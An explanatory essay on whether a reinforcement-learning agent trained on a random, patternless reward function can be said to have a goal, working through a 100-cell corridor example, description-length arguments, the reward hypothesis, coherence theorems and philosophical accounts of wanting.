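# Whether an agent trained on an unstructured reward function can be said to have a goal

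## What is an unstructured reward, and why ask whether it gives an agent a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. Each time it acts, its situation changes and it receives a number, the reward. Training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation. Engineers usually write that rule with a task in mind, so it has a pattern, such as 1 for winning the game and 0 for everything else. But a reward function doesn't mathematically need a pattern. An unstructured (or arbitrary) reward function gives every situation its own value, and the shortest way to state it is to list the values one by one. An agent can train on such a list just as it can train on "1 for winning". Whether the trained agent has a goal depends on what the word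 "goal" adds to a description of its behaviour, and researchers in the theory of AI agents disagree about that.

### A corridor of 100 cells

Picture 100 cells in a row, numbered from 1 to 100. At each time step the agent stands in one cell and may step left, step right or stay, except that it cannot step left from cell 1 or right from cell 100. It then collects the reward of the cell it has just entered, or stayed in. (The corridor comes from no source, and all figures for it are own calculations.)

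The vocabulary is standard, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets it out in full. The cells are the states, meaning the situations the agent can be in. Left, right and stay are the actions. A policy is the rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, and in the corridor one can write it as a string of 100 letters, one L, R or S per cell. The agent's objective is to maximise its expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

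$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and the textbook's term for such an agent is "myopic". As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent gives later rewards more weight. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Every finite problem of this kind has at least one optimal policy, and some have many because different actions can be equally good.

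A patterned reward on the corridor might give 1 in cell 70, the exit, and −0.01 in every other cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in cell 67, walks straight to the exit and stays there receives −0.01 twice and then 1 at every step, for a return of about 8.08. If it never moves, its return is −0.1. Walking to the exit also gives a higher return than staying put from every other cell outside the exit, so the optimal policy is to step right in cells 1 to 69, stay in cell 70, and step left in cells 71 to 100. The small penalty discourages delay, but a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 already does that, so a reward of 0 outside the exit would produce the same policy.

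The second reward is unstructured. Each cell is assigned a whole number from 0 to 255, drawn at random and independently of all the other cells. The numbers are drawn once and then stay fixed, so the agent can learn them as reliably as it can learn where an exit is. Suppose cells 41 to 45 are assigned 17, 203, 88, 240 and 9, and suppose for the moment that the agent cannot leave this stretch. A myopic agent in cell 42 compares 17, 203 and 88 and stays where it is for ever, although 240 is two steps away. A far-sighted agent accepts one step at 88 to reach the 240. Moving becomes better than staying when $88(1-\gamma) + 240\gamma$ exceeds 203, which happens at a discount factor of about 0.76. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards, and with an unstructured reward the discount factor can matter in almost any cell.

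Rewards like the second agent's have little practical use, but they do appear in research. One reason is that a theorist may not know which reward function a future agent will have, and a random draw can represent that ignorance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses formal versions of both corridor rewards. One is an indicator function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, so the optimal policies go to that state and stay there. The other draws a value for each state independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead draws a separate value, uniformly between −1 and 1, for every transition from one state to another. The corridor would then need 298 random numbers instead of 100, one for each move the agent can make.

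### How long is the shortest description?

Algorithmic information theory offers a definition of "no pattern" that does not depend on how messy a list looks. The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) illustrates it with a row of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print, and with the digits of π, which look random but can also be produced by a short program. If someone filled the corridor's cells from the digits of π, the reward would look arbitrary to anyone walking through the corridor but would still count as patterned.

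We can find three baseline figures for the corridor by counting. In each case, the writer and the reader of the description already know the corridor's layout.

The agent has two choices in each end cell and three in each of the 98 cells between, which makes $2^2 \times 3^{98}$ policies, or about $2.3 \times 10^{47}$. Specifying an arbitrary one takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 157.3 bits.

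Naming a single cell, such as the exit, takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. A full description of the exit-seeking policy must also include the rule "walk to the named cell and stay there", but this rule takes the same number of bits whichever cell is named.

A list of 100 rewards takes 800 bits if each reward is stored in eight bits. Grading the rewards more finely, with sixteen bits each, would take 1,600.

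What happens in a longer corridor matters more than any one of these numbers.

| Cells in the corridor | Name one cell | List an arbitrary policy | List 8-bit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 157 bits | 800 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,584 bits | 8,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 15,848 bits | 80,000 bits |

The lists grow in proportion to the corridor's length, while naming a cell takes about 3.3 more bits each time the corridor becomes ten times as long.

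A randomly drawn reward could have a short description, but this is very unlikely because there are far fewer short programs than possible rewards. Grünwald and Vitányi show that among all strings of $n$ bits, the fraction with a description more than $k$ bits shorter than the string itself is less than $2^{-k}$. For the 800-bit reward list, this means that fewer than one draw in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A random draw is therefore a safe way to get an unstructured reward, though no test can certify that a particular list is unstructured, because description length is uncomputable. A compression program can show that a list has a shorter description, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

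A more awkward caveat is that the shortest program depends on the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem: for any two general-purpose languages, the description lengths they assign to the same object differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This is because a program in the second language can be run in the first by putting a translator in front of it, which adds only the translator's length. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that statements about how description length grows are meaningful, but that a bare statement of the form "this object has complexity $b$" does not mean much.

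*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting the constant to be hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, not tens of thousands. Hundreds of bits is a lot for a corridor of 100 cells, where 157 bits are enough to pick out any policy by its place in a numbered list. The Python line `print("R"*69+"S"+"L"*30)`, which prints the exit-seeking policy, is longer than that: it has 24 characters, or 192 bits at eight bits each. With 1,000 cells and the exit at cell 700, the corresponding line needs 26 characters, or 208 bits, while the numbered list needs 1,584. The small corridor is therefore useful for showing how the counting works, but a difference of a few dozen bits there proves nothing, and the real contrast is in the table's lower rows.

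*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to add one special rule to an ordinary language so that a very short code word prints a chosen random-looking string. A particular unstructured reward could therefore have a tiny description in that language. The trick works for only a few rewards, because the counting bound holds in every language and nearly all of the $2^{800}$ possible reward lists will still need long descriptions. To rule the trick out, one has to fix the language before looking at the reward.

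### Two players of tic-tac-toe

The question about goals came out of a debate on AI risk. One common argument is that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against people. This argument assumes that such systems have goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, tried to clarify what that assumption means in a post called *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*.

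Shah's example is a pair of programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and runs minimax, a procedure that searches possible continuations and picks the move that guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent. The other uses a lookup table that lists one move for each position. The two programs make the same move in every position, so nobody could tell them apart by playing against them. Yet most people would say that the minimax program is trying to win and would hesitate to say the same of the table.

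Then the rule changes, and three in a row now loses. The minimax program takes in the new rule and still plays perfectly. The lookup table goes on making its old moves and loses to any halfway competent opponent. For Shah this is the point of talking about goals in the first place: to say that an agent pursues a goal is to make a prediction about what it will do in circumstances it has not met before. (On the corridor, the corresponding change would be to move the exit from cell 70 to cell 20. An agent that looks for the exit turns round, and a stored string of 100 letters still leads to cell 70.)

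The table player could also be said to have a goal, namely to act according to its table. Shah called this a "weird complicated goal" that perhaps should not count. Shah thought "human well-being" should count as a goal, while "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but conceded having no theoretical way to draw the line. In the comments, some readers asked whether a goal was involved after all, since something with a purpose presumably produced the table. The reply was that there was one, but that it need not be inside the program that plays.

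Michele Campolo returned to the two players in July 2020, in the post *Goals and short descriptions*, and proposed that they also differ in description length. Campolo's examples are mazes, and the two corridor rewards are one-dimensional versions of them. In one maze, every square has the same small negative reward except the exit, which has a reward of 1. In the other, the squares have many different values "with no recognisable pattern", and Campolo concludes that the agent there has no goal, because no description of its policy is shorter than a list. Description length depends on the language used, so Campolo asks the reader, in an appendix, to imagine that all the programs are written in the same language.

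The second maze is a harder case than either player in Shah's example. Shah's minimax program searches for good outcomes and has a short description, while the lookup table has neither feature. An agent that is optimal for an unstructured reward may compare outcomes and give up a reward now for a larger one later, much as the minimax program does, but its reward function takes as long to write down as a lookup table. Anyone who says whether this agent has a goal has to say which of the two features a goal requires.

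No settled definition of a goal exists to answer the question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reviews attempts to detect goals from behaviour or find them in a system's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The textbook view is that an unstructured reward does give an agent a goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the "reward hypothesis", which equates goals and purposes with the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. On this view, collecting as much of an unstructured reward as possible is a goal like any other. Campolo disagrees, defining a goal as a short description of what an agent does across many situations. If the agent's behaviour can only be described by listing what it does in each situation, then by this definition it has no goal.

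## Is it enough for having a goal that the agent maximises some reward function?

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) agrees with the textbook that it is enough. It describes the agent's goal as maximising expected reward and requires only that the rewards stay within fixed bounds. But the field also uses "goal" in an everyday sense. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) contrasts the goal of maximising return with goals such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. In this everyday sense, the agent that seeks the corridor's exit plainly has a goal, but it is much less clear whether the agent with the random numbers does.

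So the claim that maximising a reward function is enough for having a goal needs more support than how people talk. One argument for it comes from the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, and another from a theorem in decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### From goals to rewards, and back again

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. His claim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

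Read closely, this claim is that every goal can be captured as the maximisation of some reward. To show that the corridor agent has a goal, one needs the converse, that maximising any reward counts as having a goal. The converse does not follow from the original claim.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds, and its result comes closer to supplying the converse. It defines a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as "cell 42, right; cell 43, right; cell 44, stay". The paper then assumes that any goal can be expressed as a preference relation, which is a ranking of gambles over histories. One policy is better than another for a given goal if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces rank higher. The hypothesis becomes the claim that, for every such preference relation, some reward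 and discount factor rank policies in the same order.

In that form, the claim does not always hold. It holds for preferences that satisfy five axioms, four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Of those four, completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

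The random rewards in the corridor satisfy all four axioms. Suppose the agent can take a single step into cell 44 for a reward of 240, cell 42 for 203, or cell 45 for 9. Any two of these numbers can be compared, and their order cannot form a cycle. Mixing the same third reward into both sides of a comparison adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't change which is larger. And a gamble that gives 240 with probability $p$ and 9 otherwise is exactly as good as a certain 203 when $240p + 9(1-p) = 203$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.84.

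The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would also hold if someone swapped the numbers in cells 44 and 45, or shuffled all 100. They restrict how preferences fit together, but not what the preferences are for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function, which gives each outcome a number, has a higher expected value for whichever gamble is preferred. The numbers need not follow any pattern.

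Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom because the first four only guarantee a utility for whole histories. One can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings, but to compute it the agent might have to remember everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories A and B must shrink the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that is the same for every A and B. In terms of preferences alone, the agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

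$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

For an agent that adds up discounted rewards, the utility of $t \cdot A$ is $r(t) + \gamma u(A)$. If we substitute this, both gambles come out at

$$\frac{r(t) + \gamma u(A) + \gamma u(B)}{1+\gamma}$$

The reward $r(t)$ appears on both sides, so the axiom holds for any value of $r(t)$. Each of the corridor's $2^{800}$ possible reward lists therefore gives a preference that satisfies all five axioms.

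Some sensible tasks do not satisfy the axioms. Suppose a sentry must walk back and forth between cell 1 and cell 100 endlessly. In cell 50, the sentry has to step right on the way out and left on the way back. If rewards depend only on the cell, some policy that looks only at the current cell is always optimal, so no such reward can make the patrol better than every policy of that kind. One extra bit of state, recording which end the sentry visited last, solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues mention the same kind of repair for an agent that dislikes variance in its returns. Without the extra state, the axioms exclude a patrol that takes one line to describe but admit every random list of rewards, so they do not test how much sense a goal makes.

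Answering "yes" still requires every coherent preference to be a goal, which nobody has proved. Bowling and colleagues assume the reverse, that goals can be expressed as preferences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". I think the same applies to the converse claim, that maximising any reward function amounts to having a goal. Most objections to the hypothesis concern goals that rewards leave out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single number cannot represent values that someone regards as incomparable, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on single-number rewards. Neither objection applies to an agent whose reward is defined as a single number.

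### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah, whose two tic-tac-toe players appeared earlier, used this permissiveness as an objection. For any of the corridor's $2.3 \times 10^{47}$ policies, however pointless, we can call the policy $\pi$ and define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always follows $\pi$ has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and a single departure at step $k$ reduces the return by $0.9^{k-1}$. So $\pi$ is optimal for this reward, and the same construction works for every policy.

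The same construction works for a single stretch of behaviour: if we assign utility 1 to the history that actually occurred and 0 to all others, the agent has done the best it could. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the point that any observed behaviour is therefore consistent with coherence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule this out, because most of them concern preferences between gambles, which an observer can't see by watching an agent walk down a corridor.

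Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used a similar construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that a reward for well-behaved agents exists in principle. They collected all acceptable histories in a set and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to that set. Shah uses the idea to reach a different conclusion, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* derives from two premises. The first is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and the second is that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The argument is valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny the second premise and accept that a rock has the goal of lying where it is.

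Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour ran into a related problem much earlier. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then receives the same reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such answers "just silly" and explains that Ng and Russell therefore turned the task into an optimisation problem, looking for a reward that clearly separates the observed policy from other policies.

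The zero reward rules nothing out, because every policy maximises it. Only one policy maximises Shah's reward, but whoever writes that reward down has to copy it from the policy. The random numbers in the corridor have neither defect. Nobody copied them from a policy, and they determine nearly every move, since a myopic agent faces a tie in only about 0.6 of its 100 cells on average.

The corridor's rewards also differ from Shah's in that they belong to cells rather than to combinations of a cell and a move, which limits the policies they can make uniquely best. Suppose a policy steps right in cell 50 and left in cell 51, so that the agent shuttles between the two for ever. The agent would do better to stay in whichever cell has the higher reward, or equally well to stay in either if the rewards are the same, so no reward on cells can make shuttling the single best policy. Nor can such a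 reward make it uniquely best to stay put in both of two neighbouring cells, because moving to the cell with the higher reward would be better, and moving between cells with equal rewards would be just as good.

These are the only two restrictions. About $6.3 \times 10^{34}$ of the corridor's policies, or one in 3.6 trillion, respect them, and each of those is the single best policy for some assignment of numbers to cells. The claim that an agent's policy is uniquely best for some reward on cells is therefore weak, but it has some content.

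Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues more generally that we can learn something about real behaviour from coherence only after someone has restricted an agent's preferences to features that people find relevant. He argues that this holds whether the preferences are over states of the world or over whole trajectories. Once the preferences have been restricted, Ngo thinks it is clearer to talk openly about goal-directedness than to leave the human judgement hidden in the mathematics.

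The corridor example supports Ngo's point. The count above has content because it depends only on where the agent is, not on its route or the time, and the mathematics doesn't require that choice. But Ngo's point doesn't settle the case of the random numbers, because "relevant" can apply to the features a reward depends on or to the values it assigns them. People often care about position in a corridor, but nobody would think to care whether cell 44 is worth 37 points more than cell 42. Someone who restricts only the features will accept the random reward, while someone who also restricts the values may reject it. Campolo's demand for a short description restricts the values.

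### The twitching robot and the trained agent

Much of the triviality objection's force comes from examples like a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator. The robot twitches, and nobody is inclined to think it wants anything. Yet one can describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. If its battery dies, the function can also require the battery to die at that moment. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah for the research organisation AI Impacts, Grace (2021) grants that the twitching agent might be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories.

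The robot and the corridor agent both involve random numbers. The robot's generator produces its movements, and an observer who has seen them supplies the utility function afterwards. In the corridor, someone drew the rewards at random before the agent had acted, and training then shaped its behaviour to fit them.

This difference has testable consequences. In the earlier stretch from cell 41 to cell 45, an agent in cell 42 can stay there for a reward of 203 per step, or cross cell 43, where the reward is 88, to reach cell 44, where it is 240. With a discount factor of 0.9, above the threshold of about 0.76, an optimal agent walks, so an agent that stands still does not maximise this reward. If we lower the reward in cell 44 from 240 to 200 and train the agent again, walking is worth the equivalent of $0.1 \times 88 + 0.9 \times 200 = 188.8$ per step, less than the 203 for standing still,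 and the agent should stay. The twitching robot's utility function allows no such predictions, because an observer can write it only after the robot has moved.

So Shah's construction shows that an agent we can describe as a maximiser need not have a goal. It does not show that an agent trained on an arbitrary reward lacks one. Shah has allowed that an agent which maximises an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-driven way, reasoning that such a function must be relatively simple. That reason does not apply to the corridor, because a program can easily hold the 800-bit list explicitly in memory even though nothing shorter will reproduce it.

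The causal history leaves several things open, however, including whether the agent maximises the list on which engineers trained it, because training can fail. For example, an agent that has never gone past the 88 in cell 43 will not discover the 240 behind it, and it may settle in cell 42 for good. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward that engineers supply and the reward that the finished agent appears to be maximising.

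We can also ask whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from objective goals, where the reward reflects the wishes of an outside designer. If an agent seeks an exit, it is easy to say that its designer wanted something to reach the exit. But whoever drew the random numbers presumably didn't want anything to end up in cell 44. They may have wanted to test a theorem or an algorithm. In the debate over Shah's lookup table, some readers traced the table's purpose to whatever had produced it. We can't do the same for these particular numbers, so if they define a goal at all, it has to be the agent's own.

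A reward can be trivial even if it really caused the agent's behaviour. An engineer could pick an arbitrary policy, give the agent a reward of 1 for each move that matches it, and train the agent until every move matches. The reward came before the behaviour and caused it, and changing the reward would change the behaviour. Yet the reward function only copies the policy's lookup table. The causal history answers the objection that an observer invented the goal afterwards, but it cannot show that the reward is more than a list of moves.

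Sutton's later work doesn't treat maximising a reward as enough for having a goal either. In a 2016 essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to think of it as having one. Whether this is useful depends on the alternatives, such as describing the system's mechanism, as well as on whether some reward fits.

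### Does a want need a point?

There may be a simpler reason for hesitating to say that the corridor agent has a goal. We can't say why it should prefer cell 44, except that the cell's reward is high. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can want a thing for no reason.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe says that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and both corridor agents do well by that standard. But she thought that wanting, in people, involves more. Her example is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for any purpose. She holds that we would then try to find out what he sees in it, such as whether it symbolises something or he finds it delightful. If he insists that no such answer is needed because anything can be an object of desire, she thinks he is talking nonsense. On her view, the object need not really be good, but the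 person has to see it under some description that makes it appear desirable.

Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) gives an example that is closer to a machine. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not want to hear music or the news, or to avoid silence. Quinn does not see how this state could give him even a weak reason to turn them on, and concludes that a disposition to pursue something does not by itself make the pursuit rational.

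But Quinn's conclusion is about reasons. The man still has the disposition, and anyone who knows about it can predict what he will do when he enters a room with a silent radio. He has no goal if a goal must justify what an agent does, but the example gives no reason to deny that he has one if a goal only has to organise and explain what the agent does.

Followers of David Hume would go further and reject the demand for a rationale. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that a passion does not represent the world as being some way, so it cannot be true or false, and reason can criticise it only where it rests on a mistaken belief. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he also observed that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere.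 A man exercises for his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but if we ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. On this view, the man with the mud differs from most people only in reaching the end of his reasons sooner.

Anscombe can reply that pain is a different sort of final reason, because "it hurts" makes sense of avoiding something, whereas "it is mud" does not make sense of seeking it. Both sides agree that reasons come to an end, but they disagree about whether the final reason must point to something other people can recognise as desirable.

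Anscombe's demand that a want have a point doesn't support Campolo's demand that a goal have a short description, because a want can meet either demand without the other. "A saucer of mud" and "turn on every radio" are very short descriptions, yet they are the standard examples of wants without a point. A wine lover's ranking of 100 bottles might follow no rule that anyone could state, but liking the taste is a perfectly good reason for her to want each one.

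The same holds in the corridor. The agent with the random numbers walks to cell 44 because the reward there is 240, and the exit-seeker walks to cell 70 because the reward there is 1, with no further reason in either case. Calling cell 70 an exit makes the walk sound sensible, but the agent isn't escaping from anything. If a goal needs an intelligible point, neither agent has a goal. An argument that only the random numbers fail to give an agent a goal therefore has to rest on their lack of pattern.

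## How does the description-length argument conclude that there is no goal?

In *Goals and short descriptions*, Campolo compares two ways of specifying the same behaviour: writing out the policy case by case, and stating a reward and letting a training algorithm work out the policy. If stating the reward is much shorter, Campolo treats the reward as the agent's goal. Stating a patternless reward is no shorter than writing out the policy, so Campolo concludes that the agent has no goal.

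### The steps, with the corridor's figures

Campolo writes a policy as a string with one action for each observation. In the corridor, an observation is the number of the cell, so observations and states are the same. The writer and reader of a description both have some data about the environment, $D$, such as the layout and the effect of each move. $K(\pi \mid D)$ is the description length of the policy $\pi$ for a reader who already has $D$.

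For a typical lookup table, Campolo puts this length in bits at about the number of observations, which is right when each observation allows two actions. The corridor mostly allows three, so most cells take about 1.58 bits and the whole table takes about 157. The counting argument for reward lists also applies to policies, so fewer than one policy in 600,000 has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table's 157.

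A trained policy can take another form:

$$\pi = RL(p(D))$$

Here $p$ is a procedure that reads the environmental data and returns a reward between −1 and 1 for each observation. (Dividing the corridor's random numbers by 255 brings them into this range without changing any policy.) Often $p$ stands for the work of human designers, who decide which states deserve a reward. $RL$ is the training algorithm that turns the reward into a policy. Anyone who has $D$ and these two programs can compute the policy, so

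$$K(\pi \mid D) \le K(p \mid D) + K(RL) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant for joining the programs together.

For the exit-seeker, $p$ only has to find the exit. If $D$ marks the exit, the same few lines of code work in every corridor. If it doesn't, $p$ must also specify the exit's cell, which takes 6.6 bits in a corridor of 100. The training algorithm also adds to the description length. If it and the reward rule together take 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of code, the table is far shorter than the training route in the small corridor, and the two are equally long only at about 1,270 cells.

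| Cells | Lookup table | Training code and a named exit | Training code and random 8-bit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157 bits | 2,007 bits | 2,800 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,584 bits | 2,010 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 15,848 bits | 2,013 bits | 82,000 bits |

This is why Campolo expects the saving especially in large environments, and why the post considers agent designs, which produce a policy for each environment, as well as single policies. Ten corridors of 100 cells with ten different marked exits need ten tables, or 1,573 bits, but one exit-seeking design works in all of them.

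With random rewards, $p$ has to contain the list. Each extra cell adds 8 bits to the list and only 1.58 bits to the table, so the description through training never becomes shorter than the table, however long the corridor is. The list also can't be used for a longer corridor, because the first 100 numbers contain no information about the 101st.

Campolo then draws an analogy with ordinary language. When we say that an agent's goal is to exit mazes, we compress its policies across many mazes into a few words. We could describe the agent with the patternless reward only by listing the action or the reward for each observation. Campolo writes that this leaves "no goal which we can use to give a short description" of its behaviour.

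Read literally, that sentence allows for a goal that takes a long time to state. But Campolo wants to distinguish agents with a goal from agents without one, so the sentence seems to mean that this agent has none. That stronger claim needs the extra premise that a goal must be short to state. The figures in the table support only the literal reading.

The argument also has a gap in the middle. The inequality sets an upper limit on the length of the policy. A long reward list raises that limit but doesn't prove that the policy is long. Whether random rewards produce table-length policies needs a separate calculation.

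Campolo also says, following Shah, that every policy is the result of training on some suitable reward, so only the reward's length is informative. This isn't quite true for rewards on cells, since no such reward makes shuttling between two cells the only optimal behaviour. It is true if the reward can depend on the agent's moves, and Campolo's appendix allows for policies over whole histories. But then the reward "1 for each move that $\pi$ prescribes" is only slightly longer than the shortest description of $\pi$. Any policy with a short description therefore has a short reward, and the test only measures whether the behaviour is simple.

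### What if the numbers are on the floor?

The conclusion depends on what $D$ includes. Suppose someone paints each cell's random reward on its floor, and $D$ includes the paint. Then $p$ can be "read the number off the floor", which is very short and works in a corridor of any length. The rewards and the best move in each cell are the same as before, but by Campolo's standard the agent now has a goal, which is to collect as much of the painted rewards as it can.

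If a woman always takes the best-paid job on a list of arbitrary wages, we say she wants money. The wages may follow no rule that anyone could state, but "money" is a short description of her aim because employers have already attached the wages to the jobs. The random numbers in the corridor, however, exist only in the training program, so a description of the reward has to include them.

Campolo admits in the appendix that $D$ is underspecified, and reports in the comments that an attempt to define it more precisely in logic ran into problems. This matters because whether an agent counts as having a goal can depend on what $D$ includes. If $D$ includes the reward list, every reward function has a short description. The argument that the corridor agent has no goal works only if $D$ includes nothing beyond the layout, and Campolo gives no general rule for what $D$ should include.

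### Always step right

Shah summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter and agreed that a short description is one aspect of goal-directedness, but didn't consider it sufficient. A policy that always chooses action A has an extremely short description, but Shah wouldn't call it goal-directed.

Suppose an agent in the corridor steps right whenever it can and stays in cell 100. Its policy is 99 Rs followed by an S. A second agent that has learned to reach an exit in cell 100 has the same policy, so we can't use any measure of that string to attribute a goal to one agent and not the other. If we move the exit to cell 20, the second agent adapts while the first still goes right. This difference in response separates the two agents, but both designs still have short descriptions across all corridors.

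Campolo agreed that the agent isn't goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. One could still interpret A as its goal, but the agent would be bad at pursuing it, and Campolo suggested calling what it lacks "robustness". Suppose the agent's mechanism for stepping right jams, and a lever in cell 3 would free it. An agent that cared about stepping right would walk left to the lever, but the constant policy keeps sending the same command to the jammed mechanism.

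The reply separates having a goal from being directed towards it, as the post does. One of its examples is a quantilizer, which ranks its options by some score and picks at random from the top portion. Campolo holds that a quantilizer has more or less the same goal as an agent that always takes the best option, because both use the same score, but is less directed towards it.

The discussion under the post then turned to locality. In *Locality of goals* (2020), Adam Shimi, a member of the same group, describes this as how far from the system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is very local, keeping a room at 23 °C is less so, and preventing all deaths from cancer is less local still. A robot that merely twitches and an agent that always chooses A would both have goals about their own output. One participant suggested that the idea of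 goals as short descriptions might apply only to goals less local than these. The reply was that such goals needn't be "part of the world", but that locality did seem useful for this case.

Locality is hard to measure, though. A commenter on Shimi's post pointed out that even the temperature goal stops being very local if somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent, and suspected that the measure would sort goals into just two classes.

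Neither repair helps Campolo's case against the random numbers. Cell 44 is outside the agent, just as cell 70 is, and a far-sighted agent pushed from cell 44 to another cell between 41 and 45 will also walk back. The constant policy therefore has a very local goal despite its short description, and the random rewards concern something outside the agent even though they take longer to describe.

Shah's example doesn't show that the corridor agent has a goal either. It shows that a short description isn't enough for a goal, but Campolo's conclusion about the patternless maze depends on a short description being necessary, which Shah's objection leaves open.

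### A hundred bytes or a billion?

Another commenter asked which program we should measure. Some agents search through possible actions for the one that best achieves the goal, while others go directly from what they observe to an action. For chess, the simplest search agent is hardly more complicated than the instruction "win at chess", but a trained neural network contains a lot of information about which positions are good.

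The commenter imagined training a chess player with a 100-byte reward checker that tests for checkmate. The training code is 50,000 bytes long and uses this checker to produce a network that takes a billion bytes to store. Is the complexity of the trained player 100 bytes, 50,000 or a billion?

The sizes are made up, but the arrangement resembles AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine the score at the end of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win (Silver 2017). Training adjusts the network to predict this score and imitate the choices of a search procedure. A very short reward can therefore lead to a very large network.

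The commenter expected Campolo to answer 50,000 bytes, the length of the training code, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit how long a program may run. A program can spend a year on self-play to produce the billion-byte network, then use it to choose moves. The training code is therefore a complete description of the network and is 20,000 times shorter. The 100-byte checker isn't a complete description, because it only tests for checkmate and doesn't choose moves. Random choices during training add very little to the description if a deterministic generator produces them from a short seed, but truly random bits would have to be included.

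Even 50,000 bytes is only an upper limit, since a shorter program might print the same network. A program that plays perfectly could be even shorter, because it needs only the rules and an exhaustive search, although no computer could finish that search in practice.

Campolo did have a perfect player in mind. In the post, $RL$ stands for an ideal procedure that always finds the optimal policy. Its description doesn't get longer on a larger board, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for every new position. The commenter accepted this and explained that they had been asking about the algorithms actually running while the agent acts.

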